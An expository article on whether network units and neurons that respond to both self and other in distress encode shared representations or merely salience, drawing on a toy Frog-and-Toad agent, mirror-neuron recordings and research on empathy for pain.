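# Telling shared self-other coding from salience in units that respond to both self and other in trouble

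## What a unit that responds to both self and other might be encoding

In shared self-other coding, a brain or an artificial neural network uses one pattern of activity to represent the same specific content, whether that content concerns the agent itself or someone else. Neuroscientists began to look for it in the 1990s, after recordings from macaque monkeys revealed mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it observes another perform it. The term has since expanded to cells that respond both to what an animal undergoes and to what it observes another undergo. Some AI researchers now look for a counterpart in artificial networks, and a few try to train networks to have one. They hope that a system that represents other people's distress as it represents its own will harm and deceive them less. The evidence often starts with a unit that responds in both cases.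 That response has several possible explanations, and an obvious one is salience, meaning that the unit may respond to anything large, intense or unusual, regardless of who it happens to.

Wyrick (2025) reports a unit of this kind in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*. Wyrick trained small networks on a game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, cross rough ground. A character that runs out of energy cannot move until it catches a fly or gets help from the other. The network plays Frog. It receives 100 numbers describing the state of the game and picks one of four actions: hop, jump, leap or help. In one trained network, the unit L1N3 (layer 1, number 3) has an average activation of 0.005 when neither character is in distress, 0.048 when Frog is, 0.040 when Toad is, and 0.101 when both are. (Wyrick also gives the Frog figure as 0.042, a difference too small to matter here.) Wyrick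 considers L1N3 a candidate mirror neuron that represents self and other alike. The four averages are compatible with that interpretation, but also with many others.

### Units, directions and interventions

A unit is one artificial neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function. What comes out is the unit's activation, a single number for each input to the network. L1N3 is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes on a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

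activation = max(0, w·x + b)

Here x stands for the inputs, w for the weights and b for the constant. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. Wyrick's network has two layers of 17 units between its inputs and its four outputs. In a large language model, each layer also adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, that later layers take as input.

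Content need not sit in single units. The activations of a 17-unit layer are 17 numbers, so they mark a point in a 17-dimensional space, and a direction is a line through that space along which researchers read a concept or add it. A common recipe subtracts one average from another. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, look for a pain direction in language models by taking

v = (mean activations on pain sentences) − (mean activations on control sentences)

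and then removing from v the components that already vary most among the control sentences. The position of a new sentence along v gives its score for pain. A probe does a similar job by training: it is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. Cross-decoding trains a probe on cases about the self and tests it on cases about others, or the reverse.

An activation index is a score that researchers compute from activations under chosen conditions, without changing the network. For example, Wyrick's Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index (CMNI) takes the smaller of two increases in each unit's activation, one for Frog's distress and one for Toad's, and averages the results across units. Probes also leave the network unchanged, but other methods intervene in its computation. Ablation removes the contribution of a unit or direction to see what behavior changes, activation patching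 replaces activations in one run with those from another run, and steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs.

The two kinds of method support claims of different strength. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts. It sets three conditions for saying that a unit corresponds to the concept "blue": the unit's activation is large on the word "blue", it stays near zero otherwise, and changing it moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise places a successful probe near the bottom of its scale of evidence, since a network can hold information that it never uses. L1N3 has met the first condition for "distress". Whether it meets the second is unknown, because the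 only comparison so far is a game in which nobody is in distress.

### The rival readings

For empathy researchers, the most interesting possibility is that the system that handles one's own state also processes the other's. When someone watches a needle go into a friend's hand, for example, the system that would guard the watcher's own hand becomes active. Simulation theory holds that people understand others by re-creating their states. *The anatomy of empathy* explains that this theory calls for overlap between the neural activity of personal and vicarious experience, whereas the rival theory, that people reason about others using a kind of folk theory, fits brain areas that respond only to what happens to others. If L1N3 works by simulation, it belongs to the part of the network that handles Frog's own lack of energy, and Toad's distress also activates it.

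An agent-neutral concept is weaker. It represents "someone is in trouble" without specifying who, and it need not treat the other's state as one's own. A doctor can apply the same concept of a fracture to her own leg or a patient's, and feels no pain when it is the patient's. Neurons in the monkey amygdala behaved somewhat like this during choices about rewards for two animals. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* reports that they signaled how large the reward was but carried no information about which animal received it. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used stories about many different characters to extract directions for 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. These directions are not specific to the user or the AI assistant, and follow whichever emotion matters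 to the text at that point. The model also has one set of directions for the present speaker's emotions and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other speaker's, so a representation can be neutral between characters and still mark whose turn it is.

Salience is whatever makes an input stand out regardless of its content. It takes at least three forms, and the crudest is input magnitude, the numerical size of the unit's input. Wyrick's game encodes a character in distress as 9 and a hopping character as 4 or 5. The activation of a unit with positive weights on those inputs will therefore rise when either character is in distress, and it would rise just the same if 9 meant "asleep".

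Arousal is the intensity of an event or emotion, whether good or bad. The clearest examples of units that track it come from the basal forebrain of rats, where Lin and colleagues found neurons that burst in response to both a sugar solution and bitter quinine. *Basal forebrain motivational salience signal enhances cortical processing and decision speed* reports that cues for either outcome come to trigger the same burst, whether the cue is a light or a sound and whether the animal must move or hold still. If an experiment included only unpleasant events, such a neuron would appear to detect unpleasantness.

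The unit might also be encoding novelty, which can vary independently of intensity. In an oddball task, people watch a stream of similar stimuli for an occasional target. *Error Awareness and Salience Processing in the Oddball Task* reports that detecting the target and noticing one's own mistake both activate the anterior insula, a region that is also prominent in studies of empathy. However, the two activated partly different groups of neurons within that region in the same person, so overlap at the level of regions does not establish what single cells do.

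The unit might also be encoding shared topic or wording. "My house burned down" and "her house burned down" differ by one word, and a unit that responds to fires, or simply to "burned", will respond to both. To guard against this, Tagliabue and colleagues required that a pain representation not also respond to an emergency room, blood or the word "divorce". It is easy to misread what a unit encodes. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some neurons in the language model BERT looked interpretable from the inputs that activated them most in one dataset, but seemed to do something completely different in another (cited in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, 2025).

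A unit may also encode what to do next. I would call the fire brigade whether my kitchen or my neighbor's was on fire, so a "call" unit would respond to both fires without representing either. L2N0, in Wyrick's second layer, is a plausible example. It averages 0.0007 with nobody in distress, 0.0039 for Frog, 0.0027 for Toad and 0.0102 for both, a profile much like L1N3's. Its outgoing weight to the action "leap" is 9.62, and its weights to the other three actions are all negative. Wyrick describes it as a hub for mirrored distress, but it could be described about as well as a signal to leap.

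The last possibility is mixed coding, in which the unit responds to the two events for unrelated reasons. Such a unit is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several distinct concepts. One cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic units also arise without overlap, when the feature directions do not line up with the units. For example, L1N3 might help time Frog's jumps for flies and separately help detect that Toad needs energy. How much weight mixed coding deserves depends on how interpretable units generally are, and opinion has moved somewhat in their favor. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary units describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders,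 which researchers built to replace units with something more readable. Mixed coding is therefore a possibility to test for in each unit, but it does not justify dismissing single units in general.

### The four-cell design

The obvious experiment independently varies whether the self is in trouble and whether the other is, which gives four combinations: neither, self only, other only and both. Wyrick's four conditions have this form. Studies of monkeys use a similar design with rewards in place of trouble. *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences* (Basile, Schafroth and colleagues, 2020) cites evidence that single neurons in that region respond selectively to reward for the self, for a partner, for both or for neither.

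In the table, "sum" means the baseline plus the two separate increases.

| Reading | Neither | Self only | Other only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other's state in one's own machinery | low | high | high, perhaps weaker | above either alone, up to a ceiling |
| Agent-neutral, all-or-none ("someone is in trouble") | low | high | equally high | same as for one |
| Agent-neutral, graded ("how many are in trouble") | low | high | equally high | about the sum |
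| Magnitude | low | follows the size of the self input | follows the size of the other input | about the sum |
| Arousal | low | high | high | above either alone, up to a ceiling |
| Novelty | low if calm is common | high if rare | high if rare | highest if this case is rarest |
| Shared topic or wording | low | high | high | high, and higher if trouble words add up |
| Shared response | low | high | high | high if the same action still fits, otherwise low |
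| Mixed coding | low | high | high | often about the sum, but with no fixed rule |

The first three columns of numbers barely distinguish the readings, because every reading on the list is consistent with "low, high, high", and the CMNI uses only those three cells. The fourth column, where both characters are in trouble, separates them better. A unit that detects "someone" in trouble should level off after the first character, while one that counts characters or responds to magnitude should keep rising.

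Research on how neurons combine sight and sound has long used the same comparison. By the usual criterion, which *Measuring multisensory integration* sets out, a neuron integrates two senses if its response to the combination differs significantly from its stronger response to either alone. *Convergent approaches toward the study of multisensory perception* objects that this ignores the weaker input, and describes a contrast that takes in all four cells:

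interaction = both − self only − other only + neither

Zero means that the two effects add. A positive value means that the response to both exceeds the sum (superadditive), and a negative value means that it falls short (subadditive). For L1N3 the result is 0.1007 − 0.0483 − 0.0399 + 0.0047 = 0.0172. When both characters were in distress, the unit reached 0.101, while simple addition would have given 0.083. L1N3 is therefore not an all-or-none switch for "someone is in trouble", which would have stayed between 0.04 and 0.05.

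Failing to find saturation in layer 1 is weak evidence about whether the network has an agent-neutral concept somewhere else, because a rectified unit in the first layer can hardly level off. Suppose that Frog's distress adds 2 to the unit's weighted total and Toad's adds 2, from a starting total of −1. The activations in the four cells are 0, 1, 1 and 3, and the interaction is +1, even though the inputs only add. Starting from +1, the activations are 1, 3, 3 and 5, and the interaction is zero. As long as both kinds of distress push the total up, and the combined case simply adds the two pushes, the interaction cannot be negative. A later layer can produce a negative interaction by subtracting one rectified unit from another. With s and o equal to 1 for trouble and 0 for none, max(0, s + o) − max(0, s + o − 1) is 1 whether one character is in trouble or both are. Finding saturation can also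 mislead, because a biological neuron near its maximum firing rate levels off whatever it encodes.

In Wyrick's "both" cell, both characters are marked 9, so the input no longer shows which is Frog and which is Toad. The cell therefore changes the network's information about identity as well as the amount of distress. This could matter a lot for a unit like L1N11, which rises from 0.030 to 0.096 when only Toad is in distress but falls back to 0.036 when both are. Frog's distress may cancel the effect of Toad's, although Frog's distress alone leaves the unit slightly above its baseline, at 0.035. The unit's response may instead depend on information about which character is Toad. The four averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

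### What further conditions would add

Most of the remaining pairs of readings can be separated by adding cases in which they predict different responses. To separate distress from arousal, one can add good events as intense as the bad ones. A unit that also responds when Frog or Toad has a triumph is not a distress unit. *Separate Populations of Neurons in Ventral Striatum Encode Value and Motivation* makes the same point about reward. A larger reward raises both the value of an outcome and the animal's motivation, so rewards alone cannot show which of the two a neuron encodes, but a threatened punishment lowers value while raising motivation. To test for magnitude, one can retrain with a small number for distress and a large one for hopping. To test for novelty, one can make calm the rare condition.

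A unit might be responding only to the wording of a message. To test this, the experimenter can change the meaning while leaving the text almost unchanged. Sofroniew and colleagues had a user report taking either 1,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a safe dose, or 8,000, a life-threatening one, in otherwise identical messages. In the model's later layers, activation along the direction for "terrified" was higher for the dangerous dose, which a response to the words alone would not explain. A unit might also encode an action that both self and other trouble call for. To rule that out, the experimenter needs troubles that call for different actions.

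Two further comparisons help show how specific the content is. The first is a bad event with nobody in it, such as an empty bridge collapsing, to which a "someone is in trouble" unit should not respond. The second is a different kind of bad experience. Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*, describe an ongoing dispute over whether the brain regions active for both one's own and others' pain carry a common code for unpleasantness or separate codes for each sort of experience. A general code for unpleasantness would be more specific than salience, since it distinguishes bad from good, but less specific than a shared representation of pain. Cross-decoding helps test for mixed coding, because if the activity that separates hunger from injury in the self also separates them in the other, coincidence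 becomes a poor explanation.

Simulation and a graded agent-neutral concept of trouble are the hardest pair to separate. Both respond to trouble, ignore intensity in good events, and can add up across agents. Ablation alone may not separate them, because removing a concept used for both self and other will impair the handling of both. But simulation also predicts spillover, in which activating the representation of the other's trouble should trigger some of what the agent does about its own trouble, even where that helps no one.

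### Why the difference matters for AI

Wyrick hopes that AI systems that simulate another's state as their own may come to favor cooperation without outside rules to enforce it. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, train models to have similar internal representations when they reason about themselves and about others, with the aim of reducing deception. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) observes that such a method depends on first correctly identifying the representations of self and other. If the overlapping representations encode salience, Wyrick's hope loses its basis, because detecting salience involves no concern for anyone. For example, a limping deer is salient to a wolf that is hunting it.

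An agent-neutral concept has only a slightly stronger claim, since a fraudster also needs an accurate idea of who is in trouble. Simulation has the strongest claim, but helping still requires a separate step. In Wyrick's network, L1N3 and the other mirror candidates supply nearly all the positive input to L2N0, which drives "leap", an action Wyrick classes as self-preservation. Two units drive "help". L2N1 gets some input from L1N3, but its largest input comes from L1N9, which responds to Toad's distress and not to Frog's. L2N7 gets positive input only from L1N9 and L1N11, the two units that distinguish Toad's distress from Frog's.

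## Recordings of mirror neurons and the dispute over what they show

The longest-running argument over shared coding concerns hand movements. Area F5 is part of the macaque's premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, and many of its neurons fire when the animal grasps, holds or tears something. *Understanding motor events* (di Pellegrino, Fadiga and colleagues, 1992) reported that many of these neurons also fire when the monkey only watches an experimenter make such movements. Researchers have argued ever since about what these cells encode and what the brain uses them for, often conflating the two questions. For a unit like L1N3, the first question is what it encodes.

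### The macaque recordings

*Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996) gave a fuller account. It reported recordings from 532 neurons in F5 in two monkeys, made while an experimenter grasped food, put it on a tray, handled objects or made gestures, and while the monkey picked things up. Ninety-two neurons (17%) fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched a hand action. Another 25 responded to the sight of hand actions but not to the monkey's own movements. *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions* (Rizzolatti, Fadiga and colleagues, 1996) put the share of mirror neurons at about 20% of 300, but it counted every cell that responded to the sight of a hand action. Only 79% of those also fired during the monkey's own movements, so the share that responded to both was about 16%.

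A cell that fires both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees one may respond to different actions in each case. Gallese and colleagues therefore compared the performed and observed actions that triggered each cell. In 29 cells (31.5%) the two matched down to the manner of the movement, a match the researchers called strict congruence. One of these neurons fired when the experimenter dug food out of a hole with an index finger and when the monkey did the same, but not when the monkey picked food up between finger and thumb. In 56 cells (60.9%) the match was only broad. Most of these fired when the monkey performed one kind of action but responded to the sight of two or more kinds. The remaining seven cells showed no clear relationship.

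The 1992 recordings had produced a similar mixture. Csibra (2005), in *Mirror neurons and action observation. Is simulation involved?*, notes that for 11 of the 29 mirror neurons in that study, the observed and performed actions that made the cell fire were only "logically related". For example, a cell might fire both when the monkey saw someone put an object on a table and when the monkey itself grasped one. Csibra remarks that these actions have practically opposite goals.

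The controls for salience were good. The mirror neurons did not respond to the sight of food, to faces or to emotional gestures, including threats toward the monkey. A cell that registered arousal should have responded to the threats. Miming a grasp without an object had little or no effect, and grasping the food with pliers had a weak effect at most. In many of these comparisons, the experimenter and the food stayed the same and only the action changed.

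Expected reward and preparation for movement are harder to exclude, because a monkey that sees someone pick up a raisin may expect to get it. The timing of the responses counts against both explanations. In a typical trial, the cell fired as the experimenter grasped the food, fell silent while the tray moved toward the monkey, and fired again when the monkey took the food. Expectation and readiness should both have grown as the tray approached. Rizzolatti and colleagues also tested a group of mirror neurons while a second monkey grasped food. The recorded monkey had its hands restrained and received no food, but the neuron shown in their paper still fired.

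A further worry was that the monkey might be making small movements as it watched. Gallese and colleagues recorded from three hand muscles and one mouth muscle in separate sessions, and found no activity until the monkey itself moved. None of 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex fired during observation either. The mirror neurons might also have been purely visual, responding to the sight of the monkey's own hand. To test this, the researchers had monkeys grasp in darkness, and all 14 neurons they tested still fired.

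Mirror neurons' responses to actions on geometric solids faded after a few presentations, or even after the first, and Gallese and colleagues suggested that the monkey had stopped paying attention. Csibra replies that a mirroring process that is supposed to be automatic should not depend on attention, and that the cells may be sensitive to whether an action leads to food. Caggiano and colleagues (2012) later found stronger responses when the observed action involved an object that brought a reward. Salience therefore seems to affect how strongly these cells respond, but it does not explain why a cell responds to one grip and not another.

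### How much matching chance would produce

Csibra's most useful objection is statistical. Grasping dominated the 1996 sample: 69 of the 92 mirror neurons responded to the sight of it, and 71 fired when the monkey did it. If the two properties were unrelated, the number of cells with both would be

expected matches = 92 × (69/92) × (71/92) ≈ 53

At least 48 of the 92 cells must have had both, because 69 and 71 add up to 140. A finding that most mirror neurons match for grasping would therefore mean little. Strict congruence is less likely to arise by chance, since the grip has to match as well, but Csibra found no study that had compared its rate of congruence with the rate expected by chance.

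The first large set of human recordings did make such a comparison. Mukamel, Ekstrom and colleagues (2010), in *Single-Neuron Responses in Humans during Execution and Observation of Actions*, recorded from 1,177 cells in 21 patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes for clinical reasons. The patients watched smiles, frowns and two kinds of grip on a laptop, and performed the same four actions in response to written words. In a control task, they saw the words but had been told not to act. Mukamel and colleagues did not count a cell's response to performing an action if the cell also responded in this control, which excluded six cells that might have been encoding the word or the general idea of smiling.

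About 8% of the cells responded to both seeing and doing the same action; the researchers set the chance level at 5%. Another 7% responded to seeing one action and doing a different one. The matching cells exceeded chance in the supplementary motor area (14%), the hippocampus (11%), the parahippocampal gyrus (12%) and the entorhinal cortex (8%), and a bootstrap test, which compares the count with a simulated null distribution, gave the same result. The matching cells did not exceed chance in the amygdala or the anterior cingulate cortex.

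A flat 5% does not account for how many cells respond to each task, so I repeated Csibra's calculation on these counts. Across all regions, 443 cells responded to performing at least one action and 370 to seeing at least one. If the two were independent, 139 cells would have responded to both. The actual number was 167, a small excess. The excess in matching was larger. If each of the 167 had responded to one seen action and one performed action, picked at random from the four, about 42 would have matched, but 90 did. This comparison somewhat overstates the result, because a cell that responds to several actions is more likely to match by chance. Still, it suggests that the evidence for shared coding comes mainly from which actions a cell responds to, and that responding in both conditions adds little by itself.

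Of the 68 matching cells in the four regions that passed the test, 11 fired more when the patient acted and less when the patient watched. These cells carry information about who is acting, but an index built from two increases, like the CMNI, is not designed to detect them.

### Whether a mirror response amounts to understanding

Rizzolatti and other defenders later claimed that we understand an action because observing it activates our own motor representation of it. Hickok (2009) answered in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding* that no monkey study had tested this directly and that the human evidence counted strongly against it. A recording can show that a cell fires when a monkey watches a grasp, but not that the monkey would recognize the grasp less well without the cell. The defenders have more or less conceded the point about the monkey evidence. Guglielmi,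 Albertini and colleagues (2026) write in *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model* that after three decades there is still no causal neurophysiological evidence on what the different classes of cell do. Luca Bonini, a leading defender of the mirror mechanism, is one of the senior researchers on that study.

Another of Hickok's premises is that people understand actions they cannot perform. Five researchers debated it in *Mirror Neuron Forum* (Gallese, Gernsbacher and colleagues, 2011). Gernsbacher pointed out that most people who enjoy ballet have never danced it. Gallese agreed that understanding does not always need mirror neurons, since people recognize a barking dog without using their own motor system, but argued that only mirroring lets them grasp an action "from within". Iacoboni gave the example of tennis players, who can often tell where Federer's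 volley will land before the racket meets the ball. Gernsbacher replied that studies of people with different amounts of motor experience had already contradicted this version of the theory. The revised claim is more plausible than the original, but mirror neurons have a smaller role in it, since they would improve prediction while recognition would depend on something else.

Csibra argues that the brain must recognize an action's goal before mirror neurons respond. If the brain simulated a movement to find out whether it had a goal, it would have to simulate a mimed grasp too. Mirror neurons do not respond to mimed grasps, which suggests that some other part of the brain has already determined that there is no goal. One candidate is the superior temporal sulcus, where neurons respond best to much the same hand actions but have no motor responses. Iacoboni replies in the forum that the visual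 response would then have to precede the motor one, whereas recordings in monkeys and humans show the same timing for both. This does not fully answer the objection, because an area without electrodes could have identified the action earlier. Mukamel and colleagues, for example, found no significant difference in delay between watching and doing, but only in the cells they recorded.

If Csibra is right, a mirror neuron is closer to an agent-neutral concept than to a simulation, because it represents an action that the brain has already interpreted. The defenders' best evidence partly supports this. Umiltà and colleagues (2001) found that 19 of 37 mirror neurons still responded when the monkey could not see the final part of the action, and Kohler and colleagues (2002) found responses to the sound of an action alone. *Parietal lobe* (Fogassi and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from neurons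 in the inferior parietal lobule, which is connected to F5. Most of the cells that responded to an observed act responded differently depending on whether the act was part of eating or of placing, and they did so before the next movement began. Visual details or general arousal cannot easily explain these results. The results suggest that the cells encode what an action is for, which an observer could represent with or without simulating the action.

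### Action selection and learned association

In *Mirror Neuron Forum*, Hickok proposes that mirror neurons help to select actions. F5 also contains canonical neurons, which respond to the sight of an object and to the grasp that suits it. Researchers took these neurons to be involved in choosing a grasp, not in understanding the object. A mirror neuron could likewise connect an observed action to a useful response, which is sometimes the same action. Hickok predicts that there are also "antimirror neurons", which would connect an attack to flight, for example. This shared-response reading explains broad congruence well, because grasping food is a sensible response to seeing someone put it on a table.

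Gallese and colleagues had already argued in 1996 that the cells were not preparing a movement, because they stopped firing as the food approached. This rules out steady preparation to take the food, but not a brief activation of a possible movement that the brain then holds back. Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical and context-dependent encoding of actions*, cite several studies that connect observation responses in motor areas to preparing or suppressing movement. They also cite recordings of such responses in the monkey's primary motor cortex, so the 49 neurons that did not respond in 1996 were not typical of the whole area. The silent muscles are still good evidence that the monkeys were not moving, but successful suppression would also have kept the muscles silent.

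Cecilia Heyes has proposed that mirror neurons acquire their matching properties through ordinary associative learning. On this account, a monkey usually sees its own hand when it grasps a raisin, and the motor and visual activity occur together so often that connections form between them. Interaction with others, such as being copied, provides more of this experience. If this is right, different experience should produce different mirroring. Catmur and colleagues (2007) tested this by training people to move the index finger when they saw a little finger move, and vice versa. Before training, watching an index finger move made the observer's own index-finger muscle more excitable. After training, the pattern reversed.

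Reports that infant macaques imitate are a difficulty for Heyes's learning account, since an infant has had little time to learn and cannot see its own face. Even if the account is correct, it does not settle what a mirror neuron encodes, because a cell that came to respond to grasping through experience can still represent grasping. The account does weaken the inference that mirror neurons evolved for understanding others, since the match between seeing and doing could arise just because the two tend to occur together.

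### Lesions and stimulation

Causal evidence in humans comes mainly from brain damage and from magnetic pulses applied through the skull. In the forum, Iacoboni describes patients with damage to the inferior frontal cortex who could still perform skilled movements but had trouble putting pictures of human actions in order. They had no such trouble with pictures of physical events, such as a falling object. Gallese adds that, in several groups of patients, those who had problems performing actions also tended to have problems recognizing them. Critics point to individual patients who have one problem without the other. Gallese answers that such cases need explaining but cannot override the group results.

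Individual cases seem more important than Gallese allows for testing the claim that recognizing actions depends on being able to perform them. One patient who recognizes actions normally after losing the ability to perform them would show that this ability is not necessary for recognition. A correlation between the two deficits across patients could arise because large lesions tend to damage neighboring areas together.

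Stimulation partly avoids that problem. Michael and colleagues (2014) used magnetic pulses to disrupt either the hand area or the lip area of the premotor cortex. Disrupting the hand area made people worse at recognizing mimed hand actions, and disrupting the lip area made them worse at recognizing mimed mouth actions. This is good evidence that the premotor cortex contributes to recognizing actions. However, a magnetic pulse affects every neuron in a patch of cortex. If human premotor cortex resembles F5, where about one neuron in six qualified as a mirror neuron, most of the affected cells would not be mirror neurons.

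Guglielmi and colleagues similarly object that studies of "action understanding" have in practice tested recognition, discrimination or prediction, because the original theory gave no independent definition of understanding. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?*, Heyes and Catmur (2022) reviewed the evidence by task and judged that areas with mirror neurons help with low-level processing of observed actions, such as telling one grip from another, and with copying body movements, but not with inferring intentions. Bonini, Rotunno and colleagues (2022) remained more favorable to the mirror mechanism in *Mirror neurons 30 years later*. But the refinements that Bougou and colleagues credit to that review also depart from the original account: mirror responses depend on experience and context, single cells often carry only some features of an action, and congruence is more robust in groups of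 neurons than in single cells.

### Shared cells or a shared code

Groups of neurons can respond both when a monkey acts and when it watches an action, yet encode the action differently in each case. Suppose that two cells fire at rates of 10 and 2 when a monkey performs a precision grip, and at 2 and 10 when it grasps with the whole hand, but that these rates are reversed when it watches the same grips. Both cells respond to doing and to seeing, but a decoder trained on the monkey's own movements would get every observed grip wrong. Cross-decoding detects this because it tests whether the pattern that distinguishes the actions is the same in both conditions.

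Bougou and colleagues used it on recordings from two people with tetraplegia who had electrodes in the motor cortex and in the superior parietal lobule, a region that helps to relate vision to movement. The participants either watched a hand lift, slide or rotate an object or, because they could not make these movements, intended to make them. Of the parietal units that responded at all, 35% responded in both conditions, compared with 12% in the motor cortex. Using parietal activity, a classifier trained on intended actions identified observed ones with a peak accuracy of 82%, and one trained on observed actions identified intended ones with a peak accuracy of 93%. The corresponding figures for the motor cortex were 49% and 64%, and guessing would give 33%.

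That is strong evidence for a shared code in the parietal region, but the participants also saw the movement video while intending the action, so the classifier might have been decoding what they saw. In three extra sessions, one participant formed the intentions while looking at a still picture of a hand. Parietal cross-decoding was weaker but still significant in both directions.

In another experiment relevant to salience, one participant intended an instructed action while watching a video that could show a different one. When the video was irrelevant to the task, the researchers could not decode its content from parietal activity. When the participant had to answer a question about it afterwards, decoding rose to 53%, against a chance level of 25%, although the participant saw the same thing during the action. Relevance determined whether the region represented the observed action, but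 not which action it represented. A shared code and an effect of salience can therefore exist in the same neurons, so finding one is not evidence against the other.

These recordings also show why brain scans are a poor guide to single cells. In the motor cortex, only 11% of units responded to observation, but every electrode there picked up observation responses in the high-gamma signal, a fast electrical rhythm that pools activity from many cells. Functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, pools activity even more broadly, so overlap between doing and seeing may come from separate sets of neurons, as it did in the insula during the oddball task.

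Researchers have tried to get around this with fMRI adaptation, which relies on the fact that many neurons respond less to something repeated. If the signal in a region is lower when a person watches a grasp they have just performed than when they watch a different one, the same neurons presumably responded both times. But as Bougou and colleagues note, a region's fMRI signal mainly reflects its input and internal processing, so it could fall because cells elsewhere have adapted. A failure to find adaptation is also inconclusive. Gallese and colleagues reported that mirror neurons' responses to effective actions did not habituate, and the method would miss such cells.

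### Silencing mirror units in a model

No one can yet switch off only the mirror neurons in a monkey, so Guglielmi and colleagues did it in a simulation. They built 20 recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another. Each network had one unit for each of 355 neurons recorded earlier in macaques, with 86 from the anterior intraparietal area (AIP), 106 from premotor area F5 and 163 from premotor area F6. They trained the networks to reproduce the neurons' firing while a monkey grasped one of three objects, held back from grasping, or watched an experimenter do the same. The networks' activity correlated with the recordings at about 0.94. The researchers then set the firing of chosen units to zero and measured how well a classifier could still read the network's activity.

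To decode the monkey's own actions, the classifier had to distinguish trials with a grasp from trials without one. Silencing excitatory non-mirror units in F5 and F6 impaired this decoding more than silencing the same number of excitatory mirror units. For the experimenter's actions, silencing excitatory mirror units in AIP impaired decoding more than silencing non-mirror units there. Guglielmi and colleagues present this as a sign that mirror neurons in AIP preferentially support the decoding of others' actions. Their follow-up test gives that interpretation little support, because the gap between mirror and non-mirror units differed significantly between execution and observation in F5 and F6 but not in AIP (p = 0.376).

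Whether a unit was inhibitory, meaning that it reduced the activity of other units, mattered far more than whether it was a mirror unit. Silencing inhibitory units impaired action decoding the most in all three areas. In F5 and F6, it also impaired the classifier's ability to tell whether the monkey or the experimenter was acting, while silencing excitatory units, mirror or non-mirror, did not. Mirror and non-mirror units did not differ significantly in how they connected to the rest of the network.

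The model's most important result for shared coding may be that a classifier trained to identify the object from the monkey's own grasps performed at chance (33%) on observed grasps, and vice versa. Each object required a different grip, so the units did not encode object and grip the same way for own and observed grasps, even though many of them were mirror units. This contrasts with the human parietal recordings, but the brain areas, species and actions all differ, so both results may be right. Because the model has no body and performs no task, silencing a unit can show what information a classifier loses, but not what a monkey would do differently.

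### Tests for a mirror claim

This dispute suggests four tests for a claim that a unit mirrors distress. The test of congruence needs at least two kinds of content. Wyrick's game has only one kind of distress, so L1N3 can be neither congruent nor incongruent. Gallese and colleagues would have had the same problem if they had tested every neuron with a single grip. If the game had both hunger and injury, for example, one could test whether a unit that responds to Frog's hunger also responds to Toad's hunger but not to Toad's injury, and whether more units match than the separate response rates predict.

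Matched controls should keep the characters and setting the same while changing what happens to the characters. They should include intense events of the wrong kind, like the threatening gestures. They should also vary whether the other's distress matters to the task, since relevance alone can make a response to that distress appear or disappear.

For the population code, a decoder trained to distinguish hunger from injury in the self should also distinguish them in the other, and vice versa. Distinguishing trouble from calm would not be enough, because a salience signal could also transfer between self and other. A separate classifier should test whether the same layer still distinguishes self from other.

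The causal test is to silence the candidate units and, for comparison, an equal number of similarly active units that respond only to the self or only to the other. If the candidates carry a shared representation of hunger, silencing them should impair the response to hunger in both characters more than silencing the comparison units does, and should leave the response to injury largely intact.

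## Shared responses to pain in human and rodent brains

Research on pain is more relevant to the question about Frog and Toad than research on grasping, because it compares trouble for oneself with trouble for someone else. Much of it goes back to a brain-imaging study by Singer and colleagues, *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). The anterior insula and part of the anterior cingulate cortex became active both when volunteers received a painful stimulus and when a signal indicated that a loved one in the same room was receiving one. Activity in these regions was stronger in people with higher empathy scores. The sensorimotor cortex, the posterior insula and an area further back in the cingulate cortex responded only to the volunteers' own pain. Singer and colleagues concluded that empathy involves the unpleasantness of pain but not its bodily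 sensation.

If that is right, the brain has a shared code for something fairly specific. But learning that a loved one is being hurt is also alarming, and the overlapping regions may be responding only to that alarm.

### The salience objection

Neuroscientists often call the regions that respond to painful stimuli the "pain matrix". Legrain, Iannetti, Mouraux and colleagues argued in 2011 that the name is misleading, because this activity largely reflects the detection of salient events, painful or not. Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues (2016), in *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula*, tested the idea with electrodes at 47 sites in the human insula. They used brief painful stimuli, skin vibrations, sounds and flashes, and all four produced consistent responses in both the posterior and the anterior insula.

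Salomons and colleagues (2016) found that parts of the pain matrix respond even in people born unable to feel pain, so activity there is not enough to show that someone is in pain. Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) cite that finding in *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*. They also cite an analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies, in which the anterior insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex were among the regions most often active across all kinds of tasks.

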